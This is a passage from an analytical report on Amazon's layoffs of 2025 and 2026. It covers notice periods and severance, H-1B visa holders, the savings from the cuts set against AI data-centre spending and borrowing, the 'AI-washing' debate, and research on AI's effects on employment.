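Amazon told employees in October that its recruiters would give priority to internal candidates. Galetti did not repeat this promise in January, by which time Amazon had cut many of its recruiters. She may have just shortened the message, and the priority may still have applied. Amazon was still hiring, and in the spring of 2026 it had more openings in Washington than any other company, according to Nickelsburg (2026), in *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*.

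Employees who accepted another Amazon job before their separation date did not count as laid off, so the numbers in the notices, such as 2,198 in Washington, are upper limits on how many people had to leave. Amazon has not published how many left, and it told Virginia officials that it did not plan to send them updates. Each transfer still leaves Amazon with one fewer position, because the company eliminates the employee's old job and fills the vacancy without an outside hire.

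The January separations in Washington were due to begin on 28 April and continue until late June. Those from the October round were spread over nine dates between 26 January and 26 May, according to Asianet Newsable, so some people notified in October left after colleagues notified in January. Amazon did not explain the later dates, but it may have needed some people to finish a project or hand over their work.

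Neither of Galetti's memos contains a formula for severance pay, and Amazon told the Virginia officials that it would send eligible workers the details separately. In its accounts for the third quarter of 2025, Amazon set aside $1.8 billion for severance, which is roughly $129,000 a person if it covered only the 14,000 cuts of October, or $60,000 if it covered all 30,000. These are worldwide averages and may include costs other than the final payment, so they are a poor guide to what any one employee received.

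Galetti also did not specify how long Amazon would provide health insurance, which matters because many Americans get their cover through their employer.

The long notice period also protected Amazon. An employer that breaks Washington's law may have to pay up to $500 for each day of violation, and workers have three years to sue. Patrick Smolyn, a law student at Vanderbilt University, wrote after the October round that Amazon's approach seemed likely to spare it lawsuits like those Tesla and Twitter had faced over their notice to workers. New York law requires 90 days' notice, so Amazon had to give workers there that much.

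Those who had to look outside Amazon faced a difficult market. Halverson reported that technology companies had laid off almost 9,800 people in Washington between January 2025 and early February 2026, and that Amazon's two rounds made up about 46% of those layoffs. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told Nickelsburg that the slowdown in hiring was a bigger change for tech workers than the layoffs.

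### Employees on H-1B visas

Workers on H-1B visas can also lose the right to stay in the United States when they lose their jobs. The H-1B is a temporary visa for skilled workers, tied to the employer that sponsors them. When the job ends, they normally have a grace period of up to 60 days, or less if their authorised stay runs out sooner, to find an employer willing to file a new petition, apply for another immigration status or leave the country.

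The grace period starts when employment ends, not when the employee receives the layoff notice. Immigration authorities normally treat the last day of regular pay as the end of employment. An H-1B holder notified on 28 January with a separation date of 28 April therefore had until about 27 June, 150 days after the notice. For someone with a separation date in late June, the period ran until late August. Severance pay does not normally extend it, so 90 more days on the payroll help a visa holder much more than the same money in a lump sum. An employee who transferred within Amazon kept the same sponsor and did not need the grace period.

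After the January announcement, some people alleged that Amazon had favoured visa holders over Americans. A self-described Amazon developer wrote on Reddit that the company had laid off three of the eight senior developers on the team, and "it just so happened we were all the Americans", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Other people told similar stories, but several wrote that the layoffs in their own organisations had fallen disproportionately on holders of H-1B visas. PPC Land could not identify the people who posted and did not include a response from Amazon.

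Amazon is an obvious target for such claims because it uses the H-1B programme more than any other employer. In the 2025 fiscal year, the government approved 13,265 H-1B workers for Amazon's main services company, more than twice as many as for Meta, which came second. That figure covers only one year's approvals, so it doesn't show how many visa holders Amazon employs.

Commenters who suspected bias argued that H-1B holders are easier to control because changing employers is slow and expensive for them. PPC Land countered that Amazon pays employees at the same level within the same range regardless of visa status, and must also pay legal and application fees for visa holders. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is evidence of how managers chose whom to dismiss.

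The Reddit story is weak evidence of how Amazon chose whom to lay off. If exactly three of the eight developers were American and Amazon had picked three people at random, the chance of picking all three Americans would be 1 in 56, or about 2%. But Amazon has thousands of teams. Among 1,000 teams with the same make-up and the same number of cuts, about 18 would lose all three Americans by chance, and their members would be the most likely to post about it. Some other teams would lose only visa holders, also by chance.

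A proper test would compare the visa status of the people Amazon cut with that of colleagues in similar jobs who stayed. The comparison would also matter legally, because US law prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin and, according to PPC Land, such cases usually depend on statistics covering many employees. Amazon has not published the data needed for this comparison, and WARN notices do not have to include visa status.

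## Layoff savings set against spending on data centres

Eight days after announcing the 16,000 job cuts, Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, largely in AI data centres. The timing encouraged the view that savings from the cuts would help pay for the investment, as the analyst Sky Canaves and the experts in Nickelsburg's January report had already suggested. However, Jassy had told investors that the October cuts were "not really financially driven".

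The savings from cutting 30,000 jobs are far too small to have paid for the data centres. More plausibly, the savings helped to protect Amazon's profits while it built them.

### Results and spending up to September 2026

Amazon (2026) reported sales of $716.9 billion for 2025, 12% more than the year before, and operating income (profit before interest and tax) of $80.0 billion. But its free cash flow, the cash it brings in minus what it spends on property and equipment, fell by 71% to $11.2 billion. That spending, after subtracting sale proceeds and incentives, rose by $50.7 billion to $128.3 billion, mainly because of AI.

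In July 2026, Jassy raised Amazon's planned spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion and kept to that figure in October, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The total includes robots and satellites, so it somewhat overstates Amazon's spending on AI.

By the third quarter, Amazon (2026) was spending far more on property and equipment than its business brought in:

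| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 12 months to June 2026 | 12 months to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 638.0 | 716.9 | 775.7 | 797.4 |
| Operating income | 68.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 104.4 |
| Cash from operations | 115.9 | 139.5 | 161.4 | 168.3 |
| Capital expenditure, net | 77.7 | 128.3 | 169.0 | 210.7 |
| Free cash flow | 38.2 | 11.2 | −7.6 | −42.4 |

Net income is a poor guide to what Amazon could afford. Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, but its pre-tax profit included $53.4 billion of other income, primarily from its investments in the AI company Anthropic. Almost all of this was a paper gain, which provided no cash to build data centres.

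Amazon's capital expenditure reached $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of the earnings call published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That brought the total for the first nine months to about $172 billion. To end the year at the planned $220 billion, Amazon would have to cut spending to about $48 billion in the fourth quarter. This is possible if some of the third-quarter spending paid for property acquired earlier, since the value of property that Amazon had acquired but not yet paid for grew by $20.6 billion in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the total for 2026 will probably exceed the plan.

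### What 30,000 fewer jobs might save

Amazon does not publish the average cost of a corporate employee. A reasonable assumption is $200,000 to $350,000 a year, including salary, shares, benefits, payroll taxes and office costs. As a rough check on the share component, Amazon's stock-based pay was $19.5 billion in 2025, or about $56,000 per person if all of it had gone to the 350,000 corporate employees. The top of the range may be too high, because many of the jobs cut were probably outside the United States, where pay is often lower.

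On this assumption, cutting 30,000 jobs saves $6 billion to $10.5 billion a year, provided that Amazon does not refill them or pay contractors to do the work. Whether that seems large depends on what it is compared with:

| Compared with | Amount | Saving of $6 billion | Saving of $10.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure planned in February | $200 billion | 3% | 5% |
| Capital expenditure planned since July | $220 billion | 3% | 5% |
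| Operating income in 2025 | $80.0 billion | 8% | 13% |
| A year's depreciation on $200 billion, over six years | $33.3 billion | 18% | 32% |
| Free cash flow in 2025 | $11.2 billion | 54% | 94% |
| A year's interest at the rate of the second quarter of 2026 | $5.3 billion | 114% | 200% |

The savings from the layoffs could pay for very little of the construction. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent the equivalent of a year's savings on property and equipment every seven to 13 days. It plans to spend about $92 billion more in 2026 than it did in 2025. To cover just that increase by cutting staff, Amazon would have had to eliminate between 262,000 and 458,000 office jobs, and it has only about 350,000.

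Amazon recorded $730 million in estimated severance costs for the fourth quarter of 2025, on top of $1.8 billion for the third. The total of about $2.5 billion comes to $84,000 a job if it covers both rounds of layoffs and nothing else. At the assumed cost of a job, Amazon would recover this in three to five months. Some of the people notified in January stayed on the payroll until late June, so the third quarter of 2026 was the first in which the January cuts could have had close to their full effect.

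### How capital expenditure reaches profit

Comparing the savings with $200 billion understates their effect on profit. Amazon subtracts salaries from its profit in the year it pays them, but it spreads the cost of a server, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use it. If everything Amazon bought for $200 billion lasted six years, depreciation would be about $33 billion a year, and the savings would offset 18% to 32% of it.

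The six-year life is an assumption. Buildings last much longer, and AI chips may become outdated sooner. The yearly charge would be $40 billion with a five-year life and $20 billion with a ten-year life.

Under this accounting, a company can also raise its reported profit by spending less on staff and more on equipment. Suppose it spends $1 billion less on salaries and $1 billion more on servers with a six-year life. Its total cash spending doesn't change, but its reported costs for the year fall by $1 billion in salaries and rise by only about $167 million in depreciation, so its profit rises by about $833 million. If it spends the same on servers every year, the depreciation builds up and cancels out the whole saving in the sixth year, so the company needs the servers to be earning money by then.

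As the same build-up continues, Amazon's savings shrink relative to its depreciation. Its net capital expenditure in 2025 and the $220 billion planned for 2026 total about $348 billion. Spread over six years, that is $58 billion of depreciation a year, of which the savings would offset 10% to 18%. 鲍 reported that Jassy expects spending to rise markedly in 2027, whereas the savings from cutting 30,000 jobs do not grow in the same way.

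Amazon's reported depreciation can be compared with the layoff savings without assuming how long its assets will last. Depreciation and amortisation came to $38.9 billion in the first half of 2026, $9.4 billion more than a year earlier. At that pace, the yearly increase would be about $19 billion, and savings of $6 billion to $10.5 billion would offset between a third and just over half of it. This is probably the fairest measure of how much the layoffs could help Amazon's profits, although the depreciation figure also includes leased property and video content.

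The savings are harder to find in Amazon's results. Its operating margin, which is operating income as a share of sales, was 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest in its history. A year earlier it would have been 12.0% without the severance charge and a legal settlement. The assumed savings are worth 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points of margin, so they could account for a good part of the improvement. But AWS's operating income rose by $6.4 billion over the same period, about as much as the whole company's did excluding those two charges, so rapid growth in cloud computing could explain the record margin by itself. AWS also cut staff, so its profit may include some of the savings.

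Amazon made a small saving on general and administrative costs, which include departments such as finance and human resources. These costs fell by about $200 million in the first half of 2026, while sales grew by 18%. Stock-based pay for sales and marketing staff was 30% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier. For technology and infrastructure staff it was 1% higher, even though software engineers were the largest group in the layoff notices that listed job titles. Many dismissed engineers were still on the payroll for part of that quarter, and the cost of stock awards also depends on when Amazon granted them and at what share price.

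### How Amazon paid for the building

Cash from Amazon's business covered most of the $96.3 billion it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. The business brought in $71.4 billion, leaving a gap of about $25 billion. Amazon spent another $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items. To fund the gap and these purchases, it raised $67.0 billion of long-term debt. It also repaid $2.8 billion. It ended June with about $123 billion in cash and securities, almost exactly what it had in December.

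Amazon's long-term debt nearly doubled in those six months, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. Its June borrowing included C$14 billion (about $10 billion) from the largest Canadian dollar bond sale ever (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). That sale raised roughly as much as the layoffs would save in a year at the top of the assumed range.

Amazon kept borrowing after June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, linked a bond sale in July to building AI infrastructure. In September, Amazon sold sterling bonds for the first time, raising £4.25 billion ($5.76 billion), according to Sunil (2026) in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*.

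On 1 December, Amazon announced a further $13 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The company listed capital expenditure among the possible uses, along with acquisitions and repaying debt, according to Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026). The notes pay only 0.75% a year because buyers can also profit if the share price rises by more than 30%, Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale* reported.

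The interest on these notes is about $98 million a year, which is about what 280 to 490 office jobs are assumed to cost. The notes give Amazon more money at once than it would save in a year by cutting 30,000 jobs. Amazon is also spending about $1.39 billion on contracts to protect existing shareholders if the lenders convert the notes into shares, which adds to the cost of borrowing. Even so, Amazon does not need layoffs to raise cash when it can borrow on these terms.

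The savings could, however, cover the interest on Amazon's debt. Amazon's interest expense was $1.31 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.52 billion a year earlier. The 2026 figure is equivalent to $5.3 billion a year, slightly less than the lowest estimate of the savings. The full interest bill is higher, because Amazon counts some interest as part of the cost of what it builds and because its debt has grown since June. Repaying the loans is a more distant problem. Amazon had $2.8 billion of its end-of-2025 debt due in 2026 and $8.8 billion due in 2027, according to a schedule reproduced by edgar.tools.

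### Whether Amazon traded jobs for infrastructure

Amazon had a financial motive to cut jobs in the autumn of 2025. Amazon (2025) reported on 30 October that its free cash flow over the previous 12 months had fallen to $14.8 billion, less than a third of the figure a year earlier. On the earnings call that day, management forecast capital expenditure of about $125 billion for 2025 and more for 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Amazon had probably planned both rounds of cuts by then, when it knew that spending would rise but had not yet published the $200 billion figure.

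An extra $6 billion to $10.5 billion a year would have looked valuable when free cash flow was only $14.8 billion. It would also have given Amazon something to show investors, who worry about the spending. D'Innocenzio reported that Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on the results of October 2026, when the company was spending cash rapidly despite its record margin.

But Amazon could have kept all 30,000 people and built the same data centres by borrowing somewhat more. In July it raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion, which is two to three times the yearly savings from both rounds of layoffs. It could not have done that if its building depended on those savings.

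Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also has a long record of defending low free cash flow as a cost of growth. In a letter to shareholders, he recalled that capital expenditure on AWS had reduced free cash flow before. At a planning review in 2014, a senior leader asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" AWS earned more than half of Amazon's operating income in 2025. In October 2026, Jassy told investors that Amazon could afford its AI plans, and the company reported $578 billion in unfulfilled AWS orders, according to 鲍. Jassy has an incentive to sound confident, but his willingness to let free cash flow fall so far below zero suggests that he means it.

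His October 2025 denial is therefore believable if he meant that Amazon did not need the money. The company may still have welcomed lower costs while depreciation was rising fast.

If spending on data centres influenced the layoffs, AI was a real cause of them, though only through its cost. This explanation therefore differs from the charge of AI-washing, which is that AI was not the real cause. Internal budgets could show whether Amazon lowered its divisions' staffing targets because it expected to spend more on data centres, but the company has not published any.

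## The dispute over "AI-washing", February 2026 onwards

Within two weeks of the January announcement, Amazon had become a common example in a press debate about "AI-washing", which means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. Amazon was an awkward example because it had said in October that AI was not the reason for most of its cuts, and its January announcement did not mention AI. Given those denials, one could also suspect the opposite, that Amazon talked about culture to hide how much work software had taken over.

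### Three meanings of the term

The term "AI-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a company is. People first used it mostly for companies that claimed to use AI when they did not, according to the Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. By early 2026 people were also using it about layoffs, though they did not always mean the same behaviour by it.

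In the crudest kind of AI-washing, a company that hired too many people lays some of them off and falsely claims that AI now does their work. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, defined the term roughly this way, as "false attribution".

Premature cutting is less clearly dishonest. In these cases, executives expect AI to take over certain tasks and dismiss the people who do them before the software is ready. *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (2026), published by the research firm Forrester two weeks before Amazon's announcement, referred to such cuts when it defined AI-washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". The definition requires a financial motive, so it would not cover a company that cut too early out of sincere optimism.

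A company can also talk vaguely about AI around the time of a layoff and leave investors to connect the two. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) counted such "vague gestures toward the rise of AI" as AI-washing, along with premature cuts. The charge is hardest to prove or refute in cases of vague talk, because the company has not claimed anything definite.

### The case against Amazon

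To establish that Amazon made a false claim, a critic has to show that the company blamed AI for the cuts, had no software able to do the work, and had some other reason to cut. If the motive matters, the critic also has to show that Amazon stood to gain from blaming AI.

The evidence about software comes mainly from Forrester. In *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, one of its analysts wrote that every week clients told the firm some version of the same story: their chief executive had decided to lay off 20% of the staff and replace them with AI, and they wanted to know how. When Forrester asked whether they had a mature, tested application ready for those jobs, nine times out of ten they said no. The analyst concluded that most such layoffs were financially driven and that AI was "just the scapegoat, at least today".

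This is a consultant's impression from conversations with Forrester's clients, who are an unrepresentative group. A company whose software already works has little need to ask Forrester how to replace its staff. Amazon also builds its own AI models and agents, which most of Forrester's clients presumably do not.

The premise is still plausible for Amazon. It had most likely planned both rounds of cuts by the autumn of 2025, and Forrester described the agents of that period as more "agent-ish" than agentic. When it announced each round, Amazon named no software that had taken over the dismissed employees' work. The abilities of AI agents a year later are irrelevant because nobody could have used those agents when Amazon made the decision. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, told The New York Times that companies in general were anticipating AI that would take over jobs, but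 that "it hasn't happened yet."

Commentators have also given other reasons for the cuts. Chris Martin, a researcher at the employer-review site Glassdoor, told Zillman that layoffs at healthy companies may be "a little bit of a hangover effect" from the fierce competition for staff a few years earlier. Zillman thought Amazon's cuts were due to "boring business basics like trimming corporate bloat". Fortune (2025) had already called it "likely an oversimplification" to attribute the October round mostly to AI replacing people. The New York Times article reported that most analysts believed Amazon was freeing up money for AI investments, although the savings would cover only a few per cent of that spending.

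Several economists argued, as David Autor had after the October cuts, that companies can gain by blaming AI for job cuts. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told The New York Times that cutting jobs in anticipation of AI sends a "very investor-friendly message", much more so than admitting that the business is struggling. Rogelberg reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story".

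Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, imagined what a chief executive would say instead of admitting mismanagement: "The world is changing quickly, and we're going to rightsize the company". Five days before Rogelberg published this, Galetti had used similar words in a message to Amazon's staff, describing "a world that's changing faster than ever", but she gave bureaucracy as the reason for the 16,000 cuts.

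The incentive applied only partly to Amazon, because its profits were rising and Jassy had already admitted to investors that the company had too many layers of management.

The accusation of AI-washing is weakest on whether Amazon blamed AI at all. It rests on Jassy's June forecast and Galetti's October memo, neither of which attributed any particular cut to AI. The New York Times article said that Jassy "later walked back the connection between layoffs and AI", but this makes his two statements sound more contradictory than they were. His June prediction was about the next few years, which is consistent with his denial in October that AI explained the cuts Amazon had just announced.

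The accusation that Amazon made a false claim therefore fails. Cappelli, Kinder and Gimbel did not make that accusation in their quoted remarks, which were about companies in general.

The October memo is better described as vague than as "AI-washing". It led several news outlets to report that AI was a cause, but Amazon would hardly have denied this twice within three days if it had wanted investors to believe it.

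Premature cutting is harder to rule out. Jassy expected AI to make the corporate workforce more efficient, and managers who agreed might have accepted smaller teams as a result. His qualification in October, "not right now, at least", is compatible with this. However, Amazon has not published any instruction telling managers to plan cuts that way.

### The suspicion that "culture" hides AI

Amazon also had reasons to play down AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans feared that AI would cause permanent job losses, Rogelberg reported. Amazon employees had reacted angrily to the June memo. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would require companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). A company that had automated office jobs might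 well have preferred to attribute the cuts to removing layers of management.

On the other hand, Amazon sells AI agents to other companies, and replacing its own staff with them would have been a persuasive demonstration. Forrester noted that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, attributed some of Salesforce's layoffs to its own AI products. Amazon did not use its October or January cuts to advertise its agents. Either it had no such success to report, or it judged that the bad publicity would outweigh the benefit.

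The two suspicions cannot both be right about the same job. If Amazon made a false claim about AI, then AI had not taken over the work and there was no automation to hide. Forrester's argument that few companies had suitable software also makes concealment less likely, since there would have been little to conceal. If that argument holds for Amazon, Jassy's denial was probably broadly true.

A milder version of the concealment theory is more plausible. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) identifies a central difficulty in studying AI and jobs: distinguishing anticipation from adoption, because companies may change their hiring plans before they use any AI tools. If Amazon's executives wanted smaller teams partly because they expected AI to help, Jassy's denial would be accurate about the software already in use but would leave out part of the company's plans. Critics could then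 call the same decision AI-washing if Amazon advertised the expectation, or concealment if it kept quiet.

### What Amazon told New York State

Only New York's layoff notice required Amazon to answer a direct question about automation, and HR Grapevine listed Amazon among the companies that left the box unticked. Amazon probably left it unticked for the January round too, since no employer had blamed AI or automation in a notice by May, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), and the state's 90-day rule required Amazon to file well before then.

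Employers are meant to tick the box if technology contributed to a layoff, even if it was not the main reason. Amazon left it unticked, which is slightly at odds with its statement in October that AI was not behind "the vast majority" of its cuts, since that suggests AI was behind some of them. If AI was behind 10% to 20% of the cuts, and New York was typical, it would have contributed to between 66 and 132 of the 660 layoffs in New York City, and Amazon should have ticked the box. Perhaps none of the AI-related cuts were in New York, or the spokesperson was just being cautious and had no particular jobs in mind.

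Amazon may also have understood the question differently. National Law Review explained that the state added it to the form without amending the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they must answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clearer guidance.

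It is suspicious that none of the 160 companies that filed in New York ticked the box. AI was a stated reason for about 4.5% of the job cuts that US employers announced in 2025. If each company independently had a 4.5% chance of ticking the box, the expected number of ticks would be about seven, and the probability of none would be 0.955^160, or about 1 in 1,600. But a few large companies may account for most AI-related cuts. If only 1% of companies had such cuts to report, the probability of no ticks rises to about 1 in 5. The blank forms suggest but do not prove that employers mention AI more readily to investors and the press than to state officials. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had identified employers' reluctance as an obstacle before the rule took effect.

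Lawmakers have tried to strengthen disclosure requirements. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected with AI or other new technology, and California will require notice of AI-related layoffs from July 2027, Giella reported. New York's legislature has passed an AI Labor Information Act, and the governor has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it. If she signs it, employers' first reports will be due on 1 March 2027, according to The National Law Review.

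Even a stricter rule would need to define an AI layoff. Another New York bill would cover job losses "caused in whole or in substantial part by the introduction or expanded use" of AI or other automated technology. That would include job losses at an office where software has taken over the work. It would probably exclude jobs cut to help pay for data centres, because the company has not automated those employees' work.

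### The count of job cuts attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, publishes a monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers, grouped by the reason given. Zillman reported that the firm counted about 1.2 million cuts in 2025, of which 55,000, or 4.5%, were linked to AI. Oxford Economics used nearly the same figures to argue that AI was a minor cause of layoffs, and suspected that even this share was exaggerated.

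The share has risen sharply since then. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gave the totals up to November 2026, and Giella reported the number attributed to AI:

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced job cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |

AI's share rose partly because other layoffs fell, especially in government. Government cuts fell by 92% to 23,794, which implies roughly 300,000 in the same months of 2025. Without those cuts, AI's share in 2025 would have been about 6%, assuming none of them were attributed to AI. But AI-related cuts also grew, to 2.6 times the previous year's figure. The 4.5% figure is now outdated as evidence that employers rarely blame AI.

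The count is also uneven from month to month. In May 2026 employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI, about 40% of that month's total, according to CME Group (2026). May accounted for more than a quarter of the year's AI-related cuts up to November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that the share was 28% in November, after three quiet months. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI too.

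These numbers measure what employers say, so they cannot show whether companies are telling the truth. The count is too high if companies falsely blame AI and too low if they hide automation. It also records plans, some of which may take years to carry out. Blumenfeld mentioned that Procter & Gamble intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

Whether Challenger, Gray & Christmas classified Amazon's 14,000 cuts of October 2025 under AI or under restructuring could have changed the 2025 total for AI-attributed cuts considerably. The cuts equal about 9% of the 153,074 that all US employers announced that month, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025), and about a quarter of the 54,694 attributed to AI by November of that year. Galetti's October memo was not easy to classify because it praised AI in the middle of an explanation about layers.

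Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that by October 2026, both Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour data company Lightcast were arguing that a layoff plan must name the work that AI changes. This is a sensible test of any claim that AI caused a layoff. Neither of Galetti's memos would pass it, but she did not claim that AI was doing the dismissed employees' work.

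### The Yale Budget Lab's comparison of occupations

Researchers can look at what jobs people hold instead of relying on employers' explanations. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reported on one such study, which Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues published on 1 October 2025, four weeks before Amazon's first cuts. They examined how the mix of occupations in the United States had changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

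Their main measure was a dissimilarity index, which compares each occupation's share of all workers at two dates. If *a* and *b* are an occupation's shares at the earlier and later dates, the usual formula is

D = ½ × Σ |*b* − *a*|,

where the sum runs over all occupations. The result is the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. For example, if programmers fall from 5% to 4% of workers and nurses rise from 5% to 6%, with no other change, the index is 1%.

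The researchers found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the difference was small and had begun before AI was in wide use at work. They also sorted occupations by "exposure", meaning the share of an occupation's tasks for which people can use a tool like ChatGPT. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in highly exposed occupations should fall. The researchers wrote for Brookings that this share had stayed "remarkably steady" over 33 months. Rogelberg added that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before.

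The Yale Budget Lab repeated the analysis on 14 October 2026 and still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This matters because AI had become much more capable in the intervening year.

The method has limitations. It classifies an occupation as exposed if AI could help with the work, even though employers may not be using AI. It could also miss a shift in hiring from junior to senior programmers, because the total number of programmers may not change.

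Rogelberg wrote that the Yale study suggested there was "something to Amazon's assertions" that AI was not displacing its workers. Zillman and The New York Times also cited the study, and Kinder and Gimbel, two of the economists most often quoted on AI-washing, co-wrote it. Several articles that seem to confirm each other therefore rely on much of the same evidence.

The Yale figures are weak evidence about Amazon in particular, because they would look the same whether AI had replaced all of the workers Amazon cut or none. Forrester's forecast equates 6.1% of US jobs with 10.4 million, which implies about 170 million US jobs. Even if all 30,000 of Amazon's cuts had been in the United States and everyone affected had changed occupation, the dissimilarity index would have changed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

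### Studies that find an effect on young workers

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable.

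They adjusted for shocks that affect a whole company, so a general hiring freeze after the pandemic should not produce this result. The decline was also concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work rather than assist workers, and it persisted when they excluded technology firms. Overhiring is therefore a less convincing explanation for this pattern than for Amazon's layoffs.

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about university graduates. For those whose subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

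*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no effect in a government household survey. Fairlie and Wu examined June to August 2026 because they reasoned that AI was by then used widely enough to have a measurable effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

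The two studies of graduates conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead earns less but does not add to the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu also studied recent graduates as a group, and a loss among those with the most exposed degrees might not show up in the average.

### Fewer layoffs than missed hires

If AI is reducing employment, it seems to do so mainly by slowing hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster. Kaymak's finding differs from the Yale finding that Rogelberg reported in February,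 perhaps because Kaymak had more recent data. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggested that AI's effects might be appearing as slower hiring.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) finds an effect on pay but no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure to AI by how people actually use the AI model Claude. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations, but there was no significant effect on the pay of top earners, who presumably include many of Amazon's office staff. S&P Global (2026) concluded from its business surveys that companies' recent staff reductions "cannot be attributed solely to AI", and that other factors were often at least as important.

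In the studies that find displacement, young people struggle to get hired while experienced employees keep their jobs. Amazon instead dismissed 30,000 people within a few months, including directors, managers and senior engineers. The research fits better with the analyst Gil Luria's prediction after the June memo that Amazon would need to hire fewer people. It makes AI a somewhat less likely explanation for a sudden mass layoff, but economy-wide averages don't rule out an exception, and Amazon adopted AI earlier and more heavily than most employers.

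## AWS's AI agent for sales and technical support, March 2026

In March 2026, The Information's *AWS Accelerates Internal AI Agents Following Staff Cuts* reported that AWS was building AI agents for sales, business development and other groups that had just lost people. McNamee's summary of the report, *Amazon Web Services building internal AI agents to automate functions*, says that one agent helps salespeople answer customers' technical questions, which had been part of the work of thousands of technical specialists. One source said that the January cuts had included such specialists. Former AWS employees thought the company intended the agents to do work that the dismissed groups used to do.

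This report comes closer than any other published report to naming software that does the work of people Amazon laid off. But AWS was still developing the question-answering agent in March, so the agent is very unlikely to have taken over the specialists' work by January.

### What a technical specialist does

AWS divides its customer-facing staff into account managers, solutions architects and specialists, according to an AWS article about its sales tools. Broadly, an account manager manages the relationship with a customer, a solutions architect designs the system the customer would run on AWS, and a specialist has deep knowledge of one area, such as databases or security. Specialists also help customers come up with new products, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon's AI Revolution Leaves Some AWS Workers Behind*.

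A customer's technical question can pass through several people at AWS, and each hand-off takes time. If a bank that wants to move its payment records to AWS asks how quickly a particular database would recover from a data centre failure, the account manager probably doesn't know and asks the architect, who may pass the question on to a database specialist. The specialist might answer from memory, look for a document or call the engineers who built the product. According to McKinsey's *Lessons from our alliances*, one financial institution told AWS that a smaller competitor using AI had produced a solution in two hours, while AWS had needed several hand-offs between experts. AWS therefore had a commercial reason to automate some of this work whether or not it laid anyone off.

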